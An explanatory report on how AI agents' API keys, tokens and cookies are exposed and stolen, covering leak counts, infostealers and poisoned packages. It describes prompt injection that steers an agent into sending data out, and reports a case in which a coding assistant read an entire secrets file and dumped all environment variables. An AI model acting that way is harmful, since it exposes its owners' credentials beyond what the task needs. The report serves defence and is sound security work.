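# Theft of API keys and tokens from AI agents

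## What credentials does an AI agent hold, and why can a thief use them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as searching a mailbox, editing code or updating a record in a customer database. Most of the services behind those tools require proof of who is calling, so the agent needs credentials. A credential is any secret that provides this proof, such as an API key, a token, a password or the cookie that keeps a browser logged in. Credential theft from AI agents means copying these secrets and using them in the agent's place to read the owner's data, change the owner's code or run language models on the owner's account.

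Most types of credentials that agents hold are older than agents. Programmers were pasting keys into scripts long before language models could call tools, and the standards behind many of today's tokens date from 2012. Agents have greatly increased the number of programs that hold these credentials. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developer kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, passed 400 million monthly downloads in 2026, a fourfold rise within the year. An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated build systems, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

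### One tool call, step by step

Take an invented company, a wholesaler of bicycle parts, that runs one agent on a computer in its office. Staff give it instructions through a web page. It handles complaints about the company's ordering app, and for that it has four credentials:

- a key for its model provider, here Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models;
- a token for GitHub, the site where the company keeps its code;
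- an OAuth grant, meaning a permission that a user gave without handing over a password, to the customer database at Salesforce;
- a browser logged in to a freight carrier's website, which offers no interface for programs.

A customer writes that the app charged her twice. The agent's software sends her email and a list of the available tools to the model provider. The model returns short structured text that names a tool, "create an issue", and gives the values to fill in, such as a repository and a title. At this point the model has not contacted GitHub, and its output contains no secret.

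The software now fetches the GitHub token, which this office keeps in an environment variable. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and that any code running inside the program can read. The software writes the token into the authorization header, a line at the top of a web request for credentials, and sends the request over an encrypted connection. GitHub checks whether the token is genuine and current, and whether it allows new issues in that repository. If so, GitHub creates the issue and returns a confirmation, which the software adds to the model's conversation.

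GitHub has checked only the secret, not who sent it. A programmer who uses a token on the command line must also type a username, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the username isn't used to authenticate them. The call to the model provider works the same way, with the provider's key in the header. The agent makes that call at least twice here, once to get the model's choice of tool and once to send back the tool's result.

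The wholesaler could write all this integration code itself, but it would more likely install an MCP server, a program that offers a service's tools to any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's specification directs servers that run on the user's own machine to take credentials from the environment, which in practice often means environment variables and the configuration files that set them. Authorization is optional under the protocol, but a remote server that requires it must receive an OAuth access token in the header of every request.

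The MCP server usually has to log in to another service, such as GitHub or Salesforce, and Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) notes that the protocol does not specify how. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids the server from forwarding the agent's own token, partly because that service's logs could then attribute requests to the wrong party. So if a remote MCP server stands between the office agent and the customer database, there are two secrets to steal. The one on the office computer gives access to the tools that the server offers, while the one on the server gives access to the database itself, within the limits of the permissions granted.

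Agents also use skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code for a particular task. Even a skill with no credential of its own can read the agent's environment variables if its code runs inside the agent's process. A local MCP server has similar access because, by default, it has the privileges of the program that launched it.

### The four credentials compared

An API key is a fixed string that identifies the caller to a service and usually works until someone revokes it. GitHub's personal access token is similar. A user generates it on a settings page and pastes it wherever a program needs it.

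An agent that uses OAuth ends up with two secrets. Before OAuth, an application that wanted somebody's data asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard also called RFC 6749, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed all the data the password protected.

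With OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens to the agent. When the wholesaler's sales manager connected the agent to Salesforce, she typed her password and approved the access on Salesforce's own page, so the agent never received the password. It received an access token, normally short-lived, which it sends to the database with each request. It also received a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that it sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token when the old one expires.

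The browser's secret is a session cookie, a string that a website issues after login and that the browser sends back with every page request. Sites rarely publish the terms for these cookies, and they differ widely. Anthropic's *Authentication*, GitHub's guide to its tokens and Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* document the terms for the other three secrets. The Salesforce document covers an older version of the product.

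| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lives | What it permits | How it is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Anthropic, to a person or to an account for software | From 3 hours to no limit, fixed at creation | Use of the models at the account's expense, within the holder's roles | Disable (reversible) or delete (permanent) in the provider's console |
| GitHub token | GitHub, to a user | Until a chosen date, or no limit; GitHub removes it after a year without use | At most what the user can do; newer tokens can be limited to chosen repositories | The user deletes it, or GitHub revokes it |
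| OAuth grant to the customer database | Salesforce, after a user or administrator approves the application | Access token: the length of a session. Refresh token: by default, until revoked | What the approval covers, within the user's own rights | A user or administrator revokes it in Salesforce's settings |
| Logged-in browser | The website, after login | Minutes to months, depending on the site | Nearly everything the person can do on the site | Log out, or end all sessions where the site allows it |

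Keys that never expire are a common option and sometimes the default. Mistral, a French model provider, leaves its expiry policies off until an administrator enables one. According to Mistral's *API key expiration policy*, a new policy does not affect existing keys, including those without an expiry date. Anthropic still accepts an older type of key that belongs to a workspace rather than a person and keeps working after the employee who created it has left.

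Even a token with a time limit can stay useful to a thief. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* describes a control that ends a refresh token after 30 idle days, with each use restarting the count. This removes forgotten tokens but does little against a thief who uses a stolen one every week.

Some vendors are shortening the lifetimes of their credentials. Zendesk (2026), which sells customer-service software, began in February to make tokens expire by default for newly created global OAuth clients, its term for applications that connect to many customers' accounts. Existing local clients have until April 2027 to adopt the token refresh procedure. In June, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced a replacement for fixed keys, in which a program proves its identity through the cloud platform it already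 runs on and gets a short-lived token in return. According to Anthropic's documentation, a long-lived secret one step earlier in this process can still undermine it.

Permissions also tend to start broad. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three permission levels for a user's key, with the broadest as the default. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can access every repository their owner can. GitHub recommends its newer fine-grained tokens, but they cannot yet do everything classic tokens can, so people still have reasons to create classic ones.

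Revocation is quick once someone knows it is needed. Revoking a Salesforce refresh token also revokes the access tokens issued from it, according to Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth Tokens*. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, the company automatically revokes any valid token that someone pushes to a public repository. It also lets anyone who finds a leaked token elsewhere request its revocation without identifying themselves.

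### Why possession is enough

All four credentials normally work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012, RFC 6750) defines a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use just as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The term strictly applies to tokens, but other credentials share the property. Anthropic's API keys are sent in the same header under the same "bearer" label, and a copied session cookie generally works for whoever holds it.

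Under the standard, the server validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. Validation can show that the issuer made the token, that it has not expired, that it was meant for this service and that it covers this action, but not whether the sender is the office agent or someone who copied the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) likewise says that requests made with agents' stolen tokens appear legitimate to the server.

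In their standard, Jones and Hardt call keeping tokens away from unintended parties the primary security consideration, and most of their advice follows from it. They recommend encrypting every connection, issuing tokens that last an hour or less, and restricting each token to the service it is for. They also recommend keeping tokens out of web addresses, because browsers and servers save addresses in histories and logs. These measures make a leak less likely or less useful to a thief, but they have limits. Encryption in transit, for instance, doesn't protect a token that a thief copies from a disk. None of the measures stops a thief who has a valid token from using it at the service it was made for.

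Some safeguards limit the use of a stolen credential. Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to certain network addresses, and Salesforce can apply similar limits to a connected application. Some OAuth applications have their own secret, which the authorization server requires along with the refresh token. A program on a user's laptop usually cannot keep such a secret, so for these programs the MCP specification requires the authorization server to rotate refresh tokens, replacing the old one with a new one. Sender-constrained tokens work only with a private key held by the rightful user, so a thief cannot use the token alone, but the service has to support them.

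Multi-factor login does not stop a thief from using a stolen credential, because the second factor is checked before the credential is issued. The sales manager entered her password and a code from her phone at the authorization server, which then issued the token. Salesforce has no step for requesting a code when it receives that token, so the agent can use it overnight when nobody is there to enter one, and so can a thief. A session cookie also records a login that has already succeeded. For an API key, the second factor protects the console where people create keys, not the service that accepts them.

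Multi-factor login still stops a thief who has only the sales manager's password from logging in as her and approving new applications. Some sites also require a fresh code before sensitive actions such as changing bank details, so a stolen cookie may not work there. But much software has no human login, so there is no person to confirm the login on a phone. It signs in under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program (Microsoft calls its equivalent a service principal), and Hardt's standard lets an application obtain tokens this way on its own behalf.

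### What a thief gains from each secret

Reports of "stolen agent keys" often don't distinguish between three secrets: the login people use to command the agent, the credentials the agent uses to access its tools, and the key through which model usage is billed.

At the wholesaler, the command login is the password to the web page where staff type instructions. A thief who has only this password can still tell the agent to look up customers or book freight, and the agent will use its own credentials to do it. The damage can reach all the connected services at once, limited by the agent's tools and by which requests the model will carry out. If one of those tools can read files or run commands on the office computer, the thief may also be able to steal the stored secrets themselves.

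A tool credential gives access to one service, and a thief can use it there without going through the agent. Suppose the wholesaler gave its agent a single GitHub tool that creates issues, and gave that tool a classic token with full access to repositories because it was quick to set up. The agent can only create issues, but someone who steals the token can rewrite the ordering app, because GitHub enforces the token's permissions and has no access to the agent's list of tools.

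Theft of a model key mainly costs the victim money. Running AI models on stolen credentials at the victim's expense is usually called LLMjacking. Some model keys also give access to more than models. Anthropic's personal keys have the same roles as their owner, and a key that the owner did not restrict to one workspace can also work with the interface for administering the organization. Similarly, a tool credential can also be a model credential. A GitHub token can include permission to make requests to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and those requests draw on the user's paid allowance.

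The text of a stolen key or token does not show whether an agent used it. An OpenAI key found in a public file proves that somebody had an account with a model provider, but the program that used it may have been an agent, a simple chatbot or a student's script. A GitHub token taken from a developer's laptop may have been used by an agent, or only by the developer's ordinary tools. Counting leaked model keys therefore does not measure how many agents were compromised.

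### Theft and misuse in place

An attacker can also use a credential without learning it, by steering the agent that holds it. This is misuse in place, as distinct from theft, in which the attacker takes the secret and uses it from their own machine. For example, the complaint about the double charge might contain an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent complies, it makes the request with its own valid token, from its usual computer.

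Theft and misuse in place call for different remedies. Revoking a stolen token stops the thief from using it at that service, but does not undo anything the thief has already taken or set up there. Revocation only interrupts misuse in place, because the agent will follow the same hidden instruction once the owner installs a new token. Misuse in place is limited to what the agent's tools can do and leaves traces in the agent's own records, whereas a thief can use the credential's full permissions without leaving any trace there. Sender-constrained tokens can make a copied token useless, but they do not prevent misuse in place, because the agent making the request is the rightful holder.

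Security people call the steered program a confused deputy, which Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, defines as a privileged service tricked into misusing its authority on an attacker's behalf. Schneider says this can happen in MCP because the protocol does not by itself identify which user a request comes from. A server with wide privileges may then use one person's rights to act for another.

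MCP's security guide uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in the approval process. Some MCP servers relay requests to another company's service under one fixed identity, whoever the user is. After a user has approved the server once, a cookie in the browser records the consent. An attacker registers their own program with the MCP server and gets the user to click a prepared link. The other company's login page finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The MCP server's authorization code, a temporary string that an application exchanges for tokens, then goes to the attacker, who uses it to get a working token. The guide's remedy is for the server to ask for consent separately for each program that registers.

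### What agents change

A typical business application needs a database password and perhaps a key or two, which its programmers chose in advance. Some ordinary software holds many more credentials, such as the servers that build and publish a company's code, which have long been attractive to thieves for that reason. An agent is useful roughly in proportion to what it can reach. The wholesaler's agent combines, often in one process, access to code, customers, freight and a model account, which a more cautious company would have spread over separate programs. A single malicious skill in that process could read every secret in its environment.

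The agent also takes instructions from text. A conventional program treats the customer's email as data to store or display, and unless the program has a bug, no wording in the email can change which functions run. A language model receives the email in the same stream as its owner's instructions and chooses its next tool call based on both. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Anyone who can write to the company's complaints address can therefore try to influence a program that holds four credentials.

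An agent's records can also expose its credentials. In the tool call described above, the GitHub token went from the environment variable to the request header and never entered the conversation with the model. But if someone asks the agent why its GitHub connection is failing, the agent may open the configuration file to look, which puts the token in the text the model sees. The software sends that text to the model provider again with each further step, and it may also write it to a transcript on disk and pass it to a monitoring service. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 that tokens in web addresses can end up in server logs. An agent's transcript poses a similar risk because it logs everything the model has read. Deleting the token from the configuration file leaves the logged copies in place, and only revoking the token makes all of them useless at once.

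## Where do agents leave their credentials exposed, and how often?

Agents leave credentials in the code they help write, their configuration files, their tool output and their saved conversations. Most of the figures on how often this happens come from companies that scan public code and sell protection against leaks. A scanner detects text that looks like a credential, but someone has to try it at the service that issued it to find out whether it is valid. Even if it is valid, a thief may never have used it. Only the service's access records could show whether one did, and none of the counts below draws on those records.

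### Source code and its history

Typing a key directly into a program's code, called hardcoding, is an old mistake. It is hard to undo in Git, the system GitHub uses to track code, because Git keeps every saved set of changes, called a commit. If a developer publishes a token on Monday and deletes the line on Tuesday, anyone can still read the token in Monday's commit.

The largest count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets. It found a record 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total rose because the number of public commits grew by about 43%, while the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

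Secrets for AI services grew much faster, by 81% to 1,275,105. They include 113,000 keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek, and keys for search tools and other services that developers build around models. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year, though it also reprocessed its data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable. The count does not show how many of these keys an agent used. Most of the other 27 million secrets belong to ordinary software.

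GitGuardian filters its matches with a model trained to recognize harmless text and excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates. Unfiltered scanner output can be far less reliable. When the security firm Binarly scanned software images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged programs, it found 68,101 strings in a common token format. More than 50,000 of them came from seven files of application data, according to the firm's slides, *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026).

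GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of 2025 commits listing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) and fell to 13 by December, level with the human baseline. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, so at least one of these figures must rest on a different count. The number of these commits grew from 22 in January to over 2 million in December.

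GitGuardian notes that the drop coincided with a new Claude model in late September. Commit size may also explain part of the gap. From April, the Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, so they may have leaked no more per line of code than human commits did.

Private repositories contain hardcoded secrets more often than public ones, probably because developers take less care when they expect no outsiders to look. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of its customers' internal repositories and in 5.6% of public ones. A coding agent that works inside a company reads these internal repositories.

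### Settings and instruction files

Coding agents also add new kinds of files to projects, and these can contain secrets. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands. When a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder, often word for word, including any database password in it.

Claude Code does configure Git to ignore this file, but only in the developer's personal Git configuration and not in the project, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains. If a colleague copies the project to another machine, or if Git was already tracking the file, the next commit can publish it.

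In early November 2026 the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, of which 1,122, or about 1%, held at least one real secret. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that these copies contained 1,379 distinct secrets, more than a third of which opened a database directly, as well as 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most were tool credentials, and their link to an agent is unusually clear because each came from a command that a developer had approved for one.

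According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian's count for the same file was 31,088 distinct credentials, more than 20 times Apiiro's 1,379. Apiiro counted only credentials in files still visible in early November, whereas GitGuardian counted those in every file developers had pushed since January 2025, including files they later removed. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. The firm does not know why it fell.

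Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand, since the program excludes the file from Git when it creates it. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced. These findings are strong evidence against Cherny's claim, and the gaps in the ignore rule are enough to explain the leaks. Cherny said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent them.

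Standard scanners often miss these secrets. They look for known prefixes and long random strings, but a password inside a command can be an ordinary word, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* points out. Of the 1,122 files, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564, another scanner, TruffleHog, flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither.

A company that keeps its repository private can still publish the file in a package. In April 2026 the security firm Lakera monitored npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and found the file in 428 of about 46,500 packages. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that 33 of these files, in 30 packages, contained credentials.

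Developers also put secrets into agents' files deliberately. Most coding agents start every session by reading an instruction file that contains the project's conventions and setup notes. For *The New .env*, the security vendor Radware collected about 100,000 of these files from public repositories. Its researchers searched the files with broad patterns, used a language model to sort the matches, and reviewed the positive results by hand. They found about 100 usable credentials for outside services and about 300 weak secrets, such as test passwords.

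Radware's summary gives a leak rate of about 0.7% for one common type of file, but most of those credentials were weak. The rate for serious credentials in that file type is 24 in 14,289 files, or 0.17%. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the credential did not appear in the project's other documentation. Developers seem to paste a working key into the agent's file because the agent can't use a placeholder.

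### MCP configuration and command lines

An MCP configuration file lists the servers an agent should start and the settings each one needs. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. Common types were Google keys, database logins and keys for web search. Someone set up these credentials for an agent's tools, but the files alone don't show whether the agent ever ran.

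GitGuardian partly blames setup guides. The guides for some popular MCP servers tell users to write the key in the configuration file itself, either as an environment variable or as a command-line argument (a value passed to the program when it starts). Either way, the key sits in a readable file that a developer may commit, even though the first option resembles the recommended practice of taking credentials from the environment. The second option also exposes the key while the program runs, because other programs on the same computer can often see its arguments.

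Many MCP servers leave users little choice but to store a static key somewhere. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), from the security company Astrix, surveyed 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers. About 88% of servers mentioned credentials. 53% relied on static ones (API keys or personal access tokens), and only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

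Skverer's method was rough. A language model read each project's README file, the introductory page for users, and nobody checked the code. The search favored popular projects, and about 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. The model could not classify the credentials of 26.4% of servers, but even if all of those used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common.

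The survey measures which credentials servers require, not how many have leaked, and a static key can be stored safely. The servers' developers are not solely responsible for the reliance on static keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of the services behind these tools do not support OAuth, so the MCP server has to use a key.

### Printed output that reaches the model

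*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of leaks specific to agents. It uses a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills.

The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of credentials. They kept the 3,156 skills whose code passed a credential to a risky operation, such as printing it or sending it over the network, or whose instructions handled credentials suspiciously. They then ran each skill in an isolated container with Claude Code, and planted mock credentials in the environment variables, the configuration files and, where a skill asked for them, its arguments. Each mock credential had a unique marker, so they could trace a leak to the skill that caused it.

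The researchers ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a hidden hostile instruction. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of leaking in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run. Three of the researchers then compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They judged 907 harmless, since a skill may need to send a key to the service it was made for. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials, of which 437 did so through negligence and 83 through malice. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace held about 5,200 such skills.

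The main cause was leftover debugging code. Developers often have a program print its internal values while they test it, and some forget to remove that code before they publish. In a conventional program the output goes to a screen or a log file, but agent software adds it, like any other tool result, to the model's context, the text the model reads at every step. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token. After that, anyone who could write to the conversation, or hide an instruction in a document the model read, could ask the model for the tokens.

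Chen and colleagues counted 1,007 such issues in 352 skills, which is 73.5% of the 1,371 issues caused by negligence and 59% of all 1,708 issues, including malicious ones. Hardcoded credentials came second, with 249 issues in 107 skills. Another 110 issues involved secrets in command-line arguments or web addresses, and the last five were leftovers such as temporary files and command histories. One skill for packaging Mac applications wrote an unencrypted private signing key to a folder that any other program on most Macs could read.

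The leaks also differ in whose credentials they expose. A hardcoded key usually belongs to the skill's developer, and anyone who downloads the skill can copy it. A leftover debug line exposes the credentials of whoever runs the skill. Those are the agent's own credentials, which the mock ones represented. The 1,007 issues are weak points rather than stolen credentials. A token in the context has reached the model provider and a user who normally had access to it anyway, but a thief would still need a prompt injection, a shared agent or a saved transcript to steal it.

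The paper also states that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, but in its own tests only 283 leaked consistently under those conditions. The other 237 met the study's threshold for a leak only in the hostile runs.

One of the 83 malicious skills offered weather forecasts while it read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. SkillsMP has removed all 83. The figures for negligence could be too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and could not follow a secret once the code copied it to another variable.

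Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the hardcoded cases. Radware found such signs in only 10% to 16% of the commits that put secrets into instruction files, and concluded that people had typed most of those secrets. Radware notes that the two samples are very different, and neither percentage shows who is to blame. A person can commit AI-written text under their own name. The 72% figure also doesn't show that AI-written skills leak more often, because that would require knowing what share of all skills developers write with AI.

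### Whole files in the context, and saved transcripts

Even without faulty code, an agent can also bring secrets into its context by opening the file that holds them. In November 2026, NordLayer, a network security company, described a case that its monitoring product had observed. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a .env file, a plain text file of environment variables. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

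The assistant needed one token, but it read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI provider each time. Later, when a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant listed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It wrote in that session that it had leaked secrets into its output and recommended replacing them.

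In this case, an agent exposed both its own tool credential and several that belonged to ordinary software. NordLayer did not report that anyone misused them, and a single case from a vendor with a commercial interest can't show how common the behavior is. But the exposure required neither an attacker nor an unusual request, because the company kept unrelated secrets in one file and pointed an agent at it.

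In a small experiment, Roleke, the founder of a software company, planted realistic fake secrets in six sample projects and asked several coding agents to look around and help with setup. Every agent read at least one secret into its context in every project, on every run. A request for help with setup gives an agent a reason to open configuration files, so the rates may be lower for other tasks.

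Apiiro also found secrets in text that agents had saved and developers had committed to GitHub, including memory files, handoff notes and chat transcripts. Its total rose from 1,379 secrets to 2,539, in 1,994 repositories, when it included the transcripts, older versions of the Claude Code settings file and a second settings file that teams share on purpose. A search limited to code would miss many of these secrets.

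### How many still work, and for how long

Apiiro did not test its credentials, though one organization it notified confirmed that its key was live. GitGuardian and Radware did run tests:

| Where the secrets were | Whose credentials, mostly | Found | Working when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings files (GitGuardian) | Tools an agent used | 31,088 | 5,343 (17%) |
| MCP configuration files (GitGuardian) | Tools set up for an agent | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) |
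| Agent instruction files (Radware) | Accounts with model providers, databases | About 100 serious, 300 weak | 60% of those it could test |
| GitLab servers left open to the public (GitGuardian) | Ordinary software | 57,000 | 12% |
| Docker registries left open to the public (GitGuardian) | Ordinary software | 23,000 | 15% |

Radware's 60% is much higher than the other figures mainly because Radware left out credentials it had no safe way to test, whereas GitGuardian's percentages for agents' files are shares of everything it found. Many credentials, such as a password for a company's internal database, have no public service where a researcher could try them, so GitGuardian's percentages are minimums. But GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working credentials have little impact, for example because they open only a test system.

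In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. (A heading in its report wrongly applies this figure to all credentials leaked in 2022.) GitGuardian says many teams don't replace leaked credentials because doing so can break every program that uses them.

Deleting an exposed file does little to protect the credentials in it, because other people may already have copies. Anyone on GitHub can fork a public repository, which creates an independent copy under their own account. Deleting a file from the original doesn't delete it from the fork. Chen and colleagues found more than 50 forks that still contained credentials after they were removed from the original repositories.

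The paper's figures for the cleanup don't quite agree. It reports that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of 107 skills, but also that secrets were removed from all 107 repositories. A total of 50 forks also doesn't mean that every removed secret survived. The paper calls the remaining credentials active but describes no test of whether the services still accepted them.

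Secrets also remain in packaged software. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from Claude Code settings files in public images on Docker Hub. One token for Cloudflare, a web services company, appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

The cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies in 2025 and found verified secrets from 65% of them on GitHub, many in deleted forks and developers' personal repositories. These were the companies' own credentials, not those of their customers' agents. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes one company's token for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which was in a deleted fork and gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz tried to warn every affected company, but in half the cases its message did not get through or nobody replied.

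## How are credentials stolen from developers' machines and browsers?

Most of the secrets that agents use never reach a public repository. To steal those, a thief usually needs to run a program on the computer that holds them. One such program is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, cookies and key files and sends them to the thief. Thieves usually get it onto the computer by deceiving someone. Another is a poisoned package, a malicious version of a ready-made component that programmers download and build on. It can arrive in a routine update that nobody looks at.

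### Why malware can read the agent's secrets

On Windows, macOS and Linux, the files a program may open depend mainly on which user started it. Suppose an employee of the bicycle wholesaler set up the office agent under her own account and plays a downloaded game on the same computer. Both programs run with her permissions, so the game can open the file where the agent keeps its GitHub token. The file can't require a password, because the agent works at night when nobody is there to type one.

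Disk encryption protects the files on a computer that is stolen while switched off, but malware that runs while the employee is logged in can read them. Moving the token from a file to the operating system's password store is safer because malware can no longer just copy the file. But the agent still has to fetch the token to use it, and malware with the same permissions can often fetch it too or read it from the agent's memory.

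If the agent runs under a separate user account or on a separate virtual machine, the game cannot access its files. This does not help against a poisoned package that the agent installs, because that code runs under the agent's account.

### Infostealers and the settings of coding assistants

Infostealers were collecting browser passwords long before coding agents existed. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives the example of a doctored copy of a popular video game that installs an infostealer. The malware then takes session tokens and API keys from the browser without any visible sign.

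Google's threat researchers reported on September 8, 2026 that some infostealer operators had begun to target the configuration files of coding assistants as well as browsers. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), these files may contain plain-text API keys, along with the model routing settings that determine where the assistant sends its requests. A thief can use these settings to find the address of a company's private AI gateway, a server that forwards requests to several model providers. A key for the gateway is of little use without that address.

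A key in such a file usually belongs to an account with a model provider or to a gateway. If the file also lists MCP servers, it may also contain the agent's tool credentials. Google's finding shows that thieves want these files, but it doesn't show how many they have taken. Underground prices give thieves a reason to look for them. Mitchell reports that average prices for accounts with services such as Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor more than doubled in 2026.

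### What a stolen browser session proves

When a browser sends a session cookie, the site looks up the account linked to the cookie and serves the page. The cookie shows that someone logged in to that account and that the session has not ended, but not that they logged in from the browser now sending it.

To replay a session, a thief loads the copied cookie into another browser and opens the site. The session is already logged in, so the thief doesn't need a password or a code. Some sites compare a session's browser and location with earlier ones, but Kirk describes how thieves get around this with "anti-detect" browsers and proxy networks, which disguise the machine and its location. A site can also bind a session to the victim's device, but ordinary cookies aren't bound this way.

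Kirk's team at Okta, which sells login and identity software, analyzed 7 gigabytes of infostealer data released on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The team found thousands of valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys in plain text. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, that is fewer than two keys per 100 machines.

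The number of keys may be low because many of the victims weren't programmers. Anyone can catch malware from a pirated game, and most people who use AI services log in through a browser and never create a key. Kirk also warns that the counts for Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover the general login for all their services. A stolen Google session might give access to Gemini, but its owner may never have used Gemini. The collection is good evidence that infostealers gather working logins to AI services in bulk. Those logins were for people's accounts, and the analysis doesn't show that an agent was using any of them.

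The thieves also took thousands of JSON Web Tokens, which contain details about the user, signed by the site that issued them. Almost 18% of these tokens contained readable personal information such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, which is useful for phishing even after the token expires. Sellers advertise session tokens together with "checker" programs that test which tokens in an old collection still work.

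An agent that works in a logged-in browser adds to this exposure. The wholesaler's agent books freight through the carrier's website, and somebody has to keep the browser logged in around the clock because an expired session would stop the agent's work. The session cookie is therefore likely to be live whenever malware copies it. The company also cannot narrow the cookie's permissions, as it could with a GitHub token. The carrier would have trouble spotting a thief by looking for odd hours or machine-like speed, since the agent already behaves that way.

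The damage grows if the agent shares an employee's everyday browser, where she is also signed in to her email and the company's bank. A separate browser profile that contains only the carrier's login keeps the agent out of her other accounts. But it does little against an infostealer, which can copy every profile belonging to the same user.

### How a package becomes a thief

Programmers install much of their code as packages from public registries, such as npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. Each package may bring in dozens of others, and installing one means running strangers' code with the programmer's own permissions.

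The simplest attack is to publish a new package with a familiar-looking name. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) found 14 such packages on npm, which one person had published within four hours. Their names resembled those of tools for the search software OpenSearch and Elasticsearch, some of their pages linked to the real OpenSearch project, and their high version numbers suggested a long history. The malicious code ran during installation, before the programmer had used the package. It searched for credentials for Amazon's cloud, tokens for a password vault, secrets from automated build systems and tokens for publishing on npm. All of these belong to ordinary software, though an agent on the same machine could have been using some of them.

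Programmers can avoid lookalike packages by checking the name, but this doesn't help when attackers add malware to a package that people already use. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how such attacks spread. Malware on a developer's machine steals their publishing tokens, and the attackers use those tokens to add malware to the developer's own packages, which then infect more machines.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

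LiteLLM is free software that lets a program call models from more than a hundred providers through one interface. It comes as a package used inside other programs and as a gateway that a company runs on a server. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month in early 2026. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically, so a developer could have it without choosing to.

The attack began with another project. On March 19, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a program that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy on its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's account of the incident by its two top executives, name three weaknesses that turned this into a disaster:

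- The build system did not pin Trivy, meaning that it did not insist on one particular version, so it fetched the malicious one.
- All steps of the build shared one environment, so a scanner that only needed to read code could also read the secrets for publishing releases.
- Those secrets were fixed tokens in environment variables and kept working after the build had ended.

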